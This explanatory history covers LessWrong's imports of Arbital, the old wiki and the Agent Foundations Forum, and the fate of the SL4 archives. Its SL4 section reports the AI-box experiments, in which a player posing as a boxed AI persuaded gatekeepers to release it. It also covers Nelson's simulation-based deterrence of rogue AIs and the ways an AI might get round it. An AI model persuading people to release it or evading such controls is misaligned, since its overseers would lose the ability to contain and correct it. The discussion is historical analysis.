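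Anyone was free to republish Arbital's text, as the volunteers had already done. But only someone who controlled the server and the domain could supply the complete data and forward the old addresses, so the LessWrong team worked with MIRI, which had been due to receive Arbital's software when Andreev closed the company. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* does not describe what MIRI handed over. It was probably a database export or something close to one, because the imported article on the orthogonality thesis has a full set of earlier versions, while Borhanian's record of Arbital's introductory page lacks them.

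The team moved only public content, so it left out unpublished drafts and the private domains. If that material still exists, MIRI presumably has it.

A few weeks before the Arbital import, the team redesigned LessWrong's wiki pages to look more like its posts, but with a table of contents that is always visible. It released the design early to find bugs and to see how many people complained. LessWrong calls its wiki pages wikitags because most of them are both articles and labels that users attach to posts. Most Arbital pages made more sense as articles alone. LessWrong already had some pages like that, mainly from its old wiki, but users could not create new ones, so the team changed that rule for the import.

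RobertM, a LessWrong developer and administrator, published the announcement with his colleagues jimrandomh, Ben Pace and Ruby. A minute later, he and Ruby posted a reading list of 38 entries, most of them on alignment.

### Which features survived

The team described what it had imported as a "decent chunk" of Arbital's features. They fall into three groups:

| Feature on Arbital | What the LessWrong team did with it |
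|---|---|
| Lenses | Rebuilt for all wiki pages, as tabs |
| Custom summaries | Rebuilt, with several allowed per page |
| Redlinks | Rebuilt |
| Claims | Rebuilt by reviving LessWrong's own prediction boxes |
| Likes | Rebuilt, without any effect on karma |
| Paths and guides | Kept on imported pages, in a limited read-only form |
| Prerequisites | Kept on imported pages, in a limited read-only form |
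| Page speeds | Kept on imported pages, in a limited read-only form |
| Relationships between pages | Kept on imported pages, in a limited read-only form |
| Private domains | Not imported |

The team published no list of what it dropped. Its announcement doesn't mention Arbital's question-and-answer system or the feature that let readers mark a page as understood. Without those marks, the software can't leave out pages a reader already knows.

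The claims feature partly revived an older LessWrong feature, which let authors put a question in a post for readers to answer with a probability. It used a service from an organization called Ought. When Ought closed the service, the LessWrong team imported the existing questions and answers and froze them. Arbital's claims were nearly identical to these questions, so the team brought the feature back for both.

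Likes replaced votes on individual edits to LessWrong's wiki pages. The team had hoped those votes would reward good contributors, but this "didn't quite work out", and readers could not have used them to judge a page as a whole anyway. Users can now like a page or a single lens, and their names are visible, as they were on Arbital. On Arbital a like also earned the author karma, but on LessWrong it only affects the page's position in the site's index. Arbital had failed because too few people wrote for it, and the import removed one of the few rewards it had offered writers.

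Lenses, which appear as tabs on a page, caused the most discussion. The imported page "More about Arbital" has a main text and five more tabs, on Wikipedia, explanation, blogging, information and discussion. Each tab has its own count of likes, from 12 for Wikipedia down to 2 for discussion. The discussion tab contains an essay by Andreev with its own title, byline and date, 30 January 2016. The essay opens with a warning that most of the features it describes do not exist yet.

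A commenter on the announcement explained the purpose of lenses by comparing LessWrong with Wikipedia. People who know a subject well often think they could write a better Wikipedia article on it, but if they do, the previous author is likely to get the new version reverted. On LessWrong, they can write a new lens, which leaves the old text alone and can overtake it if more readers like it. The commenter thought lenses would also make wiki pages read less as if a committee had written them.

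In the earlier exchange with Habryka, Gwern had been doubtful about giving wiki articles parallel versions. Gwern knew of no wiki that had done this and really succeeded, and counted Arbital among the failures. Usually there are so few editors that the extra versions stay thin and their authors soon abandon them. Yet Gwern also thought that LessWrong's users would not work hard on anonymous group articles. The *Proposal* recommended one shared article per subject, with signed personal entries below it that only their authors could edit. Lenses partly address the same problem. Gwern's objection to parallel versions applies mainly to new pages, because the lenses that came from Arbital already had text.

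Several readers disliked the name "lens". One took it to mean an automatically generated view of the same material and was confused that a lens was a separate text. Others suggested "version", "variant" or "perspective". The team kept "lens" in its interface. One reader considered lenses ordinary tabs and was pleased to see them.

Redlinks and summaries work much as before. If a page has no summary, the preview over a link shows the page's first paragraph, and if it has several, the preview has tabs too.

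Features in the read-only group now work as labels. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, for example, has the line "Requires: Paperclip maximizer" under its title. On LessWrong this only shows readers what to read first, and new articles can't include such a line. Old pages also still list their parents and children. Two of the children of *Arbital as single conversational locus*, by alexei and Eric B, are claims about how people should behave on Arbital, including one that its norms should encourage nitpicking. The team kept these parts to preserve the structure of the old content, but nobody can extend them, so that structure will fit the wiki less well as new articles appear. LessWrong also has a page that reproduces Arbital's tree of alignment topics as a list, with some duplicates removed and the articles on decision theory added.

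When a reader asked for a list of the articles a given person had worked on, the reply was that LessWrong didn't have one yet. Its user pages listed every edit separately, so someone who had revised one article fifty times would have fifty entries for it. The obormot.net mirror, a volunteer's copy of Arbital, already had such a list.

At the address of one of the "More about Arbital" lenses, GreaterWrong's copy of the Arbital page has only the two-sentence main text and the comments, without the essay in the tab. LessWrong displays the essay, so a reader who gets a lens link on GreaterWrong may have to open it on LessWrong instead.

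### One page in two copies

The effect of the conversion is easiest to see on a page that used a lot of Arbital's formatting, such as "Arbital's next pillar: discussion". The Arbital team wrote it when it was turning from mathematics to debate, and the formatting codes are still visible in the copy on the obormot.net mirror.

The mirror's copy starts with a greeting to visitors, followed by the code "[toc:]", which made Arbital insert a table of contents. Six asides interrupt the text, each enclosed in percent signs and starting with "note". A long passage about what makes discussion work sits inside another pair of codes, labelled "hidden(Parts of this pillar)", which presumably hid it until a reader opened it. The mirror shows all of this at once, including one aside in the middle of a list of good habits.

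In LessWrong's copy of the same Arbital page, the codes are gone and the six asides are numbered footnotes. The conversion program correctly handled an aside that had one percent sign at each end instead of two. It also left "[epistemic status:]" unchanged, a tag writers use to tell readers how sure they are, even though it has exactly the same form as the code for the table of contents.

| Part of the page | obormot.net mirror | LessWrong |
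|---|---|---|
| Main text | Formatting codes visible | Codes converted or removed |
| Six asides | In the running text, between percent signs | Numbered footnotes |
| Link to the page about claims | `[arbital_claim claims]` | The word "claims" |
| Person who started the debate | Anna Salamon | AnnaSalamon |

The change to Salamon's name probably comes from Arbital's links to user pages, where the software filled in the person's name. LessWrong has filled in a username instead. This hardly matters to a reader, but a search for her full name would miss the mention.

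Bylines changed in a similar way. The mirror's copy of Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015) begins with the page's original Arbital address, the author, the date of creation and the date of the last update. LessWrong's heading for the companion page by alexei and Eric B lists both editors but only the date of the last update, 20 December 2016. The names are evidently those of LessWrong accounts, since alexei appears in Arbital's records as AlexeiAndreev. Matching the accounts connects old articles with their authors' other writing on LessWrong, but a newcomer can read Arbital's plans without realizing that "alexei" founded Arbital.

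The single date in an article's heading can also mislead. The heading of the orthogonality article lists Yudkowsky "et al." and gives 20 February 2025, the day of the announcement, as the date of the last update. A user called Morpheus made that edit, which added 23 characters and removed 22. Yudkowsky last changed the article in November 2023.

The comments lost some of their context in the move. The mirror's copy of the "next pillar" page has one comment below it, in which Eric Rogstad suggests replacing "has some resistance to Eternal September" with "is resistant to Eternal September". Eternal September is an old internet term for an endless flood of newcomers who never learn a community's manners. The article now has Rogstad's wording, but the comment still makes sense because Rogstad quoted the old phrase.

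LessWrong puts the comments on the companion page behind a "Discussion" button with the number 27 on it, and GreaterWrong prints them in full below the article by alexei and Eric B. The comments are notes on a draft. One is a request to soften or remove something, "especially the word dictate", and that word is no longer in the article. Another is a suggestion to replace "database" with "network of knowledge", which the authors did. Arbital must have attached each note to a particular passage, because several of them refer to "this section" or "this part" without saying which. GreaterWrong's copy doesn't include those passages.

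The notes are still worth having. One advises the team to import all of LessWrong, comments included, before presenting Arbital as its replacement. Another, more candid than anything in the finished article, says that it is important for public relations to present the mathematics project as something other than a failure. It is unclear whether ordinary visitors to Arbital could see these notes before the import.

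### When LessWrong already had an article

LessWrong already had articles on some of the best-known ideas when Arbital's arrived. Its old article on the orthogonality thesis was a short definition: an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. Arbital's article is a long essay that distinguishes a weak form of the thesis (an agent that pursues a given goal is possible) from a strong one (such an agent need not be any more complicated or defective than the goal requires) and presents the arguments for each.

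Arbital's text replaced LessWrong's in more than one step. Someone had pasted Arbital's opening paragraphs into LessWrong's article, apparently before the official import, and this broke the formulas. Where the essay uses the Greek letter π for a policy (a plan of action), LessWrong's readers saw the word "null", which one of them thought was a broken link. RobertM traced the problem to the pasted version and corrected the symbols.

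The import then brought over the whole essay and its history, which is also on the Alignment Forum. The history is the official move's biggest improvement on the volunteers' copies. It has 33 versions of Yudkowsky's article, each with an author and a date, and shows which words changed. Until November 2023, the strong form of the thesis said that there was no extra difficulty in "creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal". Yudkowsky then changed this to "the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal". This changed the claim from one about how hard such an agent is to make to one only about whether it can exist without special complications. Readers can use the history to confirm that a critic who attacked the thesis in 2020 for its claim about creating agents would have been quoting it accurately.

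The same edit indicates that Yudkowsky could still log in to Arbital in November 2023, so the complete login failure that the LessWrong team reported happened some time in the following fifteen months.

The history is less complete on LessWrong's side. The pasted version contains Yudkowsky's new wording, so it must be later than November 2023, but the list of recent versions has nothing between his edit and Morpheus's. The team seems to have used Arbital's history in place of LessWrong's here, instead of joining the two as it had done with the old wiki.

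The discussion page combines comments from three sites. One comment is from the old LessWrong wiki, where a user complained in May 2016 that the article did not explain enough for anyone to understand the thesis, and proposed sending readers to Arbital's page. Others are from LessWrong's later wiki. The longest exchange is from Arbital, where Paul Christiano was surprised at how confident the voters were and thought 99% far too high. Yudkowsky asked what sort of failure he had in mind. Christiano suggested, among other things, that systems that simply want to reproduce and gain influence might have a basic advantage over those with other goals. Yudkowsky's article at one point summarized Christiano's doubts with the caution "if we're quoting him correctly", and readers can now compare that summary with what Christiano wrote.

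The merger also went well for corrigibility, but for a different reason. Arbital's essay now appears above LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, which includes dozens from 2012 to 2025. Articles on Arbital led mostly to other Arbital articles, but a reader who finishes this one can go straight on to ten years of later attempts at the problem. The essay is unfinished, and contains a reminder to explain utility indifference (a proposed way of making an AI neutral about whether people shut it down) and remarks that some of its paragraphs belong in a different article. Another user edited the page a month after the import but left these notes in.

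### What readers found broken

The import was large, and readers were the first to check much of it. In the comments on *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, someone reported that the link to "Pivotal Act", one of the recommended articles, did not work, and the team fixed it.

Another reader reported that every link was dead in the e-mailed copy of the reading list. The links omitted the site's name and began with `/w/`. On the website, the browser filled in the missing name, but the e-mail program read "w" as the site's name. Nobody replied. Editing the post would not have fixed the e-mails already sent, though their recipients could still open the list on LessWrong.

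A reader noticed that some words in the article on category theory had lost their endings, and guessed that the conversion had restored the titles of linked pages. If the author had written "terminal objects" by linking to the page "Terminal object" and adding an "s", the conversion might have dropped the "s". This fits the way Arbital's software filled in the titles of linked pages. If the guess is right, the same fault could appear wherever an author had adapted a title to fit a sentence, and a link checker would miss it because the links still work. The reader's report also got no reply, so it is unclear whether the team corrected the article or looked for other cases.

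Because of a fault in LessWrong's labelling system, imported pages that nobody had yet edited there did not come up when users searched for a label to put on a post. One reader found that adding a space at the end of a paragraph solved the problem, but each such edit presumably puts a new date and name on an article whose wording has not changed.

A reader reported that the first sixteen rows of the reading list slid sideways on an Android phone. A team member could not reproduce this, and the reader explained that narrowing a browser window had a similar effect between rows 16 and 17. In GreaterWrong's copy of the list, row 17 has a description of the Bayes guide but no title, so a badly formed row may have caused the problem.

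Two complaints were about the new pages themselves. A reader who wanted to make a lens found the menu for it empty. The option appeared a little later, but the reader never learned why. Someone else wanted to dispute an argument in one of Yudkowsky's essays, but clicking the comment button hid the essay and showed a prompt to propose changes to the page. The reply on *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* was that the team should probably change this, and that comments on wiki pages should be less prominent than those on posts because more of them will be out of date.

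### The old addresses

The team needed Yudkowsky's approval before forwarding any arbital.com links, and warned that getting his approval might require substantial changes to the new features and layout. It set no date but hoped to finish within a few weeks.

Arbital pages had several kinds of address, and a complete set of redirects would have to handle them all. The usual kind was `/p/` followed by the page's name, as in `/p/ai_alignment`. The site also identified pages by short codes, such as "3d" for the introductory page by Andreev. In a comment on the orthogonality article, Yudkowsky used a link made up of the code "5c" and a nineteen-digit number for a particular lens. The `/learn/` links have no obvious destination now, because LessWrong did not rebuild the software that made the reading paths.

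The other forms should be easier to redirect, because LessWrong accepts at least some of Arbital's names and short codes in its own addresses. For instance, "More about Arbital" opens under its old name, with underscores between the words, and a short code selects the lens. For many pages, a redirect would need to change little more than the site name and `/p/` to `/w/`. A reader with a dead Arbital link can try the same change by hand.

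There is one sign that the team carried out at least part of the plan. In Gwern's reprint of Habryka's comment, the word "Arbital" links to arbital.lesswrong.com. Habryka was writing about the old site before the import, so the link has probably changed since. Gwern, who distrusts redirects, may have replaced the original address after it began to forward visitors. This evidence is indirect and concerns only the home page, so links to individual articles, codes and lenses may or may not reach the right place.

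The imported material also depends on the answer. Yudkowsky's link with the nineteen-digit number is now in a LessWrong comment and still points to arbital.com.

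## What happened to the old LessWrong wiki and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum?

The LessWrong team had migrated content three times before it imported Arbital. It rebuilt the LessWrong blog in 2017 and 2018, took in the posts of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in late 2018, and started importing the old LessWrong wiki in September 2020. Most of the public text came through, but some polls and authors' names did not. For a while, readers could see some imported parts of the wiki only by opening a page's history.

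### A wiki that had moved before

The LessWrong wiki was first hosted on Wikia, a company that hosted wikis for free. In spring 2009 it moved to wiki.lesswrong.com, next to the blog. The move was probably in April, because the article count on the wiki's old front page starts from that month. User accounts did not move with the articles, so anyone who had registered on Wikia had to register again.

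The wiki's editors also had to allow for Yudkowsky's plan to copy his earlier essays from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong. Some editors were listing posts from the two blogs under separate headings, and Yudkowsky told them to use one list and rely on redirects from the old addresses. An essay of his from 2008 has since moved again, from the old LessWrong to the new one, so a link to its original address may have to pass through two sets of redirects.

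Readers thought the wiki mattered, but few wrote for it. One complained in 2009 that almost all its articles were stubs a few lines long. Another compared blog posts to journal articles and thought the wiki should be the textbook, because otherwise a newcomer in three years would have no idea where to start. A third pointed out that commenting on the blog was sociable and earned karma, while editing the wiki was neither fun nor rewarded. Arbital had the same trouble attracting writers seven years later.

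The wiki grew, but its articles stayed short. The pages the LessWrong team eventually imported average about 460 words. Under the wiki's rules, a concept could get a new article only if at least one promoted blog post had discussed it and another post had later referred to it.

### Replacing the blog

By 2017 the first LessWrong had been declining for some time. According to the LessWrong article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction around 2013. A new team wrote new software, opened it for testing in 2017, and moved it to lesswrong.com in 2018. The team got the old posts and comments from database exports supplied by Trike, the company that ran the old site.

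Readers still found gaps in the converted site. One noticed that the questions and results of old polls were missing, and wondered what else the conversion had dropped. This reader was tempted to download the whole site with wget but did not have room for it, and asked whether the team would at least keep the original database.

The team planned to keep several copies on different machines. It was less sure about releasing one publicly, because the exports contained private messages and e-mail addresses as well as public comments. A team member thought a version without the private parts would not be too difficult to make if people wanted it. At least one reader wanted one, as a safeguard and for statistical studies of the site, but nobody on the team promised to make it.

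Another reader asked for a static copy of the old site, at an address such as archive.lesswrong.com, with all the old links redirected there. If that was too much work, the reader suggested redirecting them to the Wayback Machine. Someone objected that the Wayback Machine might have missed some pages at random and saved others before the last comments arrived. The old site also hid deep exchanges behind a "continue this thread" link and used a script to load the rest of long comment sections when readers clicked "load more comments". The Wayback Machine would have systematically missed these hidden comments, so the liveliest discussions were the most likely to be incomplete.

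The team redirected old links to the converted posts instead. It watched the old site's traffic statistics to see which addresses people were visiting, and checked that the redirects covered them. This works well for popular links but can miss an address that nobody used during the changeover, such as one in the footnotes of a rarely read paper.

Addresses on the old site began with `/lw/`, followed by a short code for the post. One of these, for a comment on *Participation in the LW Community Associated with Less Bias*, still opens a page with the right title, even on the Alignment Forum's domain, since the two sites run the same software. The link therefore still reaches the right post, though the title alone doesn't prove that it reaches the right comment.

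The converted post is better for most readers than a frozen page, because they can reply to it and find newer writing from there. A frozen page would have been more useful to someone looking for a missing poll, who can now find it only if the Wayback Machine saved it.

### The Agent Foundations Forum

A second site soon moved to the new software. MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, at agentfoundations.org, ran on code by Benja Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Elliott Jin, according to *New forum for MIRI research*. The forum opened in 2015 with several months of research already on it. By 2018 it had become difficult to maintain, and its design made it hard for new researchers to join in.

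The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum also had a narrow subject. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team announced a test version of its replacement in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. Arnold described agent foundations as one of several approaches to alignment, and wanted people with other approaches on the same site. According to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, Arnold announced the test version on 10 July 2018 and the finished site opened on 29 October.

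MIRI's forum was due to close within weeks of that. Habryka promised to import everything and forward every old address, and said the team had e-mailed contributors to explain what would happen to their posts.

The team apparently could not match every contributor with an account. LessWrong's *Free Energy Principle*, a page about a theory of how brains predict what they sense, lists a post from 24 December 2016 under the name "IAFF-User-177". The initials are the old forum's, and the name looks like one generated by an import program, so the team seems to have created an account for the contributor without using their real name.

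Using a placeholder was cautious, and better than crediting the wrong person. But a search for the author's name will not find the post, and anyone who cites it has to cite a number as the author. The number suggests that the forum had at least 177 accounts, but it doesn't show how many of them became placeholders.

Other sources sometimes name a post's author. The 2016 post is only a link to an article on Medium, a blogging site. The article may name its author, but someone else could have posted the link. MIRI's launch notice calls the forum's opening post "Patrick's welcome post". For the forum's founding, the EA Forum's article cites a 2015 source by LaVictoire, which is evidently the same post.

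It is harder to tell what happened to votes and comments. The listing for the 2016 post shows zero points and no comments. Perhaps nobody responded to it, or perhaps the import dropped the responses. Old votes had no obvious place on the new site, which kept one score from all LessWrong users and another from Alignment Forum members only. Habryka's promise to import "all the content" may or may not have included votes.

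*Introduction to the Free-Energy Theory of Mind* now has a page on the Alignment Forum and also appears in LessWrong's listings, because the two sites share their posts. New readers will find it there when they browse LessWrong for recent work on the free energy principle. LessWrong users can also comment on Alignment Forum posts, while only members can comment on the Alignment Forum itself, which had between 50 and 100 members at launch. The old agentfoundations.org addresses can forward to these pages only while somebody keeps paying for the domain, which has had no forum of its own since 2018.

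For people who wrote mathematics, the new site was at first worse than the old one. On MIRI's forum, researchers wrote posts in plain text, with formulas between dollar signs in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. They could write an essay in another program, paste it in with little extra work, and later paste parts of it into a paper. The test version of the new editor treated each formula as a separate object. One researcher found that copies of a formula stayed linked, so that editing one silently changed the other.

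The same researcher reported that a formula containing only definitions became invisible and could not be edited, that search did not work inside formulas, and that copying a passage turned its formulas into useless text. Habryka answered most of the complaints in person. By the October launch, authors could switch to a plain-text editor and paste in LaTeX much as before. These complaints were about writing new posts, so they are not evidence that the import damaged formulas in old ones.

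### Sorting about 600 wiki pages

During these changes, the old wiki stayed on MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. It still got about two thousand page views a day in 2020. By then the new LessWrong had tags for labelling posts, and each tag had a page describing its subject. These descriptions were already effectively short wiki articles, so the team decided to combine the wiki and the tags. The team considered the name "twiki" but chose "Wiki-Tag" because it did better in a poll and its meaning was more obvious.

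Ruby, a member of the team, went through the old wiki's roughly 600 pages and recorded in a spreadsheet what to do with each. The team then imported 573 pages, with 266,000 words. LessWrong lists them all, in three groups:

| What the page became | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A new tag | 76 | Seed AI, Superintelligence, Whole Brain Emulation |
| Part of an existing tag | 111 | Orthogonality Thesis, Paperclip Maximizer, Value Learning |
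| A wiki-only page, which users can't attach to posts | 386 | Friendly Artificial Intelligence, Nanny AI, Utility Indifference |

Two thirds of the pages became wiki-only. The team made a page wiki-only if its concept was too minor, it overlapped heavily with another page, or it was not about a concept at all. The overlap rule was meant to spare people who tag posts from choosing among three to five nearly identical tags.

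That rule may explain why the article on "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", Yudkowsky's early name for the goal of alignment research, survived but doesn't collect later posts on the subject as a tag would. A moderator can change this by ticking a box.

The team imported pages it was unsure about and warned that some might look strange. The imported pages include a chat log from 11 April 2009, a page called "Frustrated Lesswrong Guy", and LessWrong's old "About" page, which has a new title marking it as out of date. The "About" page still describes the Discussion board as active and Main, the section for the best posts, as closed since mid-2016, though the rebuilt site has neither section.

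The imported pages gained previews, subscriptions and comments, and began to appear in LessWrong's own search. People editing the old wiki could link to another article by putting its title in double square brackets, but the new editor did not support this at first.

### Two histories on one page

The 111 pages that matched existing tags needed the most work. A program copied each old page's revision history and placed it before the tag's own history, but left the tag's visible text unchanged. A person then had to merge the two texts, choosing the better version wherever they conflicted. Until someone did this, the database held the whole old article, but visitors saw only the tag's text from before the import.

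A reader noticed that a long passage on persuasion technology had vanished from the page on "Dark Arts", LessWrong's name for manipulative ways of changing people's minds. A passage on the "Groupthink" page had vanished too, and the reader suggested giving such passages their own wiki-only pages. Someone replied that nobody had meant to remove the passages. The pages were still waiting to be merged, and their histories made the disappearance look deliberate.

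The history of LessWrong's *Dark Arts* tag shows why. Versions from the old wiki have numbers beginning with 0, the last of them 0.0.24, and the tag's versions begin with 1. The history lists how many characters each version added and removed compared with the one before. Version 1.1.0, where the tag's text starts, appears to remove 3,053 characters and add 411. The program was comparing two unrelated texts, so these figures don't mean that an editor replaced the article with a short definition. The missing passage returned in version 1.7.0, which added 2,931 characters.

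The original article, LessWrong's *Dark arts*, is still on the old wiki, so anyone can compare it with the restored text. The four paragraphs on persuasion technology were restored word for word. They argue that slides and specialist jargon make it difficult for an audience to object, and speculate that a technological singularity could turn persuasion into outright mind control.

The old introduction to LessWrong's *Dark Arts* page did not come back, although its wording is still in the page history. It defined the dark arts as rhetorical techniques that exploit people's cognitive biases to make them accept beliefs irrationally, and said they were especially common in sales, politics and religion. The current definition is wider and also covers deceiving oneself. As a result, readers who follow a blogger's 2012 link to the page for its definition now find a different one.

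The first paragraph of a tag page doubles as its link preview, so the team asked volunteers to improve these paragraphs. "Dark Arts" took several attempts, and one version began "FIXME: This definition is wrong". According to GreaterWrong's copy of the LessWrong page, the last edit was on 24 November 2021. That edit apparently removed only "bad, i.e.," from the first sentence, after the persuasion passage had returned, so the passage was missing from the page for at most about fourteen months.

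Merging could also shorten the reading lists at the end of old wiki articles. Tag pages list related posts automatically, so the team advised volunteers to keep a hand-picked post only if it had introduced the term or explained it especially well. For people's names, it recommended linking to their current LessWrong profiles instead of weak wiki pages about them. Both rules are sensible for a working wiki, but a merged page may no longer show which posts its first editors recommended.

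Volunteers worked through the merges using a chat group and a dashboard of pages that still needed attention. At one point 75 of the 111 were left. The team announced that the import was complete after dozens of hours of manual work. The announcement came no later than 3 June 2021, the date GreaterWrong gives for the last edit to LessWrong's list of imported pages. That list is slightly out of date, since it describes the import as complete at the top but the merging as "getting underway" further down.

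### The page that nobody marked

The import accidentally missed one page, "Adversarial process", a short article about settling questions by having opposing sides argue their cases, as in a court. It also mentions prediction markets, where buyers and sellers bet against each other, and Wikipedia, where editors with opposing views revise each other's work.

A reader who looked for the missing page on the new site found only LessWrong's *Adversarial Collaboration*, which describes a method for two researchers with rival theories to carry out a study together. That page had become one of the 76 new tags, and the user AlexMennen is listed as its creator. The reader thought the missing page was at least as important because it covered the general idea.

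Ruby checked the spreadsheet, found nothing marked for "Adversarial process", saw no reason for leaving it out, and said the team could still import it. But the page is not on the list of imported pages, so it looks as though nobody followed up. The team left out some other pages on purpose, including several it considered random or poor, and an outsider can't tell those omissions from this one.

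The LessWrong team has kept the old wiki online at old-wiki.lesswrong.com, where the article *Adversarial process* is still readable. Redirects still work too, so "Adversarial system" leads to the same article. The front page has a notice that the wiki is deprecated and is there "as a historical artifact", with a link to the new one. Below the notice, there is still an invitation to create an account and start editing. The page lists 564 articles, nine fewer than the team imported, probably because MediaWiki doesn't count every page as an article.

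The old wiki also has an index of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, where LessWrong's editors listed the concepts that each post introduced or discussed. "How An Algorithm Feels From Inside", for example, has six entries, including free will and the sequence on reductionism. The team imported a companion page of summaries for that year but not the index. They may well have considered it redundant, since tags now serve much the same purpose. The index is still useful to historians because it shows how early readers connected the essays before the site had tags.

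The old wiki thus has a copy of its original pages at a separate address, which some readers had wanted for the old blog. That copy may not last, because the team's stated goal was to import everything of substance and then turn the old wiki off. In the discussion of the import, a team member also promised that the pages left behind would stay accessible. To do both, the team would first have to move those pages, including "Adversarial process", somewhere else.

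## What is left of SL4 and the other early mailing lists?

Most of the public messages on SL4 and the Extropians list are probably still readable, mainly in copies that Wei Dai hosts. The Extropians record has a gap of about a year and a half before the list's successor begins. Much less is left of the lists that outsiders could not join. Of these, decision-theory-workshop mattered most to alignment research, but the public can read little of it beyond what members chose to repost.

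### What people argued about on SL4

Yudkowsky ran SL4 for people who already knew the basics. When Yudkowsky (2002) announced the list's first live chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one and warned that moderators might step in during the chat too. Its contributors included Yudkowsky, Dai, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. A link to a message from August 2007 ends in the number 16600, so if the archive numbered its messages consecutively, the list had produced more than 16,000 by then, roughly an eighth of the size of the old Extropians archive.

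Dai started a thread called "supergoal stability" on 3 May 2002, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. A supergoal is the goal that an AI's other goals serve, and the thread discussed whether it would stay the same as the AI changed itself. Goertzel thought nobody could work this out in advance. He compared the problem to weather forecasting, where forecasters had trusted their intuitions about stability until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He expected the serious study of goal systems to begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as clever as chimpanzees.

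Yudkowsky replied the same day that this was the wrong way to look at a mind, because someone who sees self-improvement as random drift will not look for the forces that make it more than drift. He said that building a friendly AI is more like working out one's own philosophy than like commanding a person or making a tool, but that a builder can't rely on any of these comparisons, because each implies behavior that the AI will not have unless somebody puts it there. He complained of a "horrible double bind" because he needed moral language to explain friendly AI but had to do without it to build one. Goertzel was asking for experiments and Yudkowsky for a theory that would come before them, and the exchange did not settle which was possible.

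Rolf Nelson made a stranger proposal, apparently in the summer of 2007, for deterring rogue AIs. People who fear that somebody will build one promise that if they ever have a friendly AI, it will run many simulations of rogue AIs at the moment when each decides whether to destroy humanity. The friendly AI will give a simulated AI what it wants, such as the completion of a long calculation, if it spares the people around it, and will shut it down if it attacks them. A real rogue AI can't tell whether it is one of the simulations, so it may decide that sparing humanity is safer.

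People had discussed deterring AIs long before. On the Extropians list in August 1996, Hanson argued that law and force would restrain a malicious AI as they restrain people. In the worst case, he wrote, "we would hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps its kin too. Nelson's version was for an AI already too powerful to restrain this way.

One objection was that a clever AI could rewrite itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such threats. Someone on LessWrong later worked out when this would benefit the AI. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of finishing its calculation if it leaves the Earth alone, and a 99% chance if it turns the planet into computing hardware, since nobody could then switch it off. If it ignores the threat, it succeeds only if it is not in a simulation. Ignoring the threat therefore helps only if the AI is more than about 96% sure that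 its world is real, so a 5% suspicion that it is in a simulation would be enough to deter it.

That calculation works only for an AI whose goals can be met in a simulation. Another critic pointed out that a paperclip-maximizing AI may not count simulated paperclips, in which case it loses nothing by acting as if its world were real.

Nelson collected further problems with the plan on a blog, which also has the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). An AI might destroy the world before considering the question. Its programmers might build in their own belief that their world is real, or the AI might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, whatever the consequences. Nelson considered the plan a last line of defense that would need a good deal of luck but had a non-negligible chance of success.

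Nelson also found that the philosopher Adam Elga had published the idea earlier, in a 2004 paper. In it, Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate, so Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson guessed that Elga would not actually surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

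SL4 also carried reports of the first AI-box experiments. In these, one person plays an AI locked in a computer and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out, using only typed conversation. By July 2002, Yudkowsky had played the AI twice, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, and both had let him out. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) linked to seven SL4 messages about the two sessions.

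Yudkowsky deliberately left the conversations out of those messages. When a member of the Extropians list asked to see them, he answered, "Still secret. That's part of the point." He explained that readers of a transcript would say the argument would not have worked on them, whereas people who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper have a harder time reasoning that it couldn't happen to them. Even a perfect copy of every list would therefore contain only the results of his experiments. Justin Corwin, who also ran AI-box experiments, posted part of a transcript to SL4, so the list preserved some of the evidence from his.

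### The attempt to close the list

Dai last started a thread on SL4, "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers", in September 2008. By 2011 almost all posts to the list were spam.

On 13 March 2011, Gwern wrote to SL4 proposing that its owners shut it down properly by publishing a tarball (a single file containing all the e-mails) and turning off the mailing software. Gwern wrote that there was no shame in this. Few people answered, and they did not agree. Gwern then sent a second e-mail comparing SL4 with livelier places, including LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and the continuing Extropians list. LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4. Gwern promised to leave after another month and announced all this on LessWrong. Nothing worth reading appeared on the list in that month, and Gwern left.

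Some LessWrong readers found the campaign irritating, and one asked whether Gwern was going to keep complaining until the list closed. Others discussed why SL4 had faded. One had been willing to subscribe to a mailing list but had commented on Overcoming Bias instead, because they thought many potential readers would not subscribe. Gwern thought repetition, too few links and weak moderation mattered more. Yudkowsky had described the list differently nine years earlier. Gwern suggested that someone compile the best of SL4 to spare readers the rest, and offered to try after finishing a similar project on an anime mailing list, but made "no promises".

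A reader who remembered Nelson's idea and Corwin's transcript didn't mind if nobody could post any more, but wanted the archive to stay online so that people could still link to individual messages.

Another asked why the archive shouldn't stay at sl4.org. It consisted of finished web pages, which did not need a working mailing list behind them. Gwern replied that the domain name alone cost at least $8 a year and that the messages ought to last until 2070. Gwern thought Yudkowsky probably would not pay more than $600 to keep the address that long. (At $8 a year the total would be $472, so the estimate evidently allowed for higher fees.) Gwern guessed that sl4.org would be gone by 2030 at the latest.

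The Wayback Machine had copies of the SL4 archive up to February 2009, which Gwern counted as an existing backup. Gwern did not want closing the list to depend on someone also making a tarball, because Gwern expected that busy people would do neither if they had to do both.

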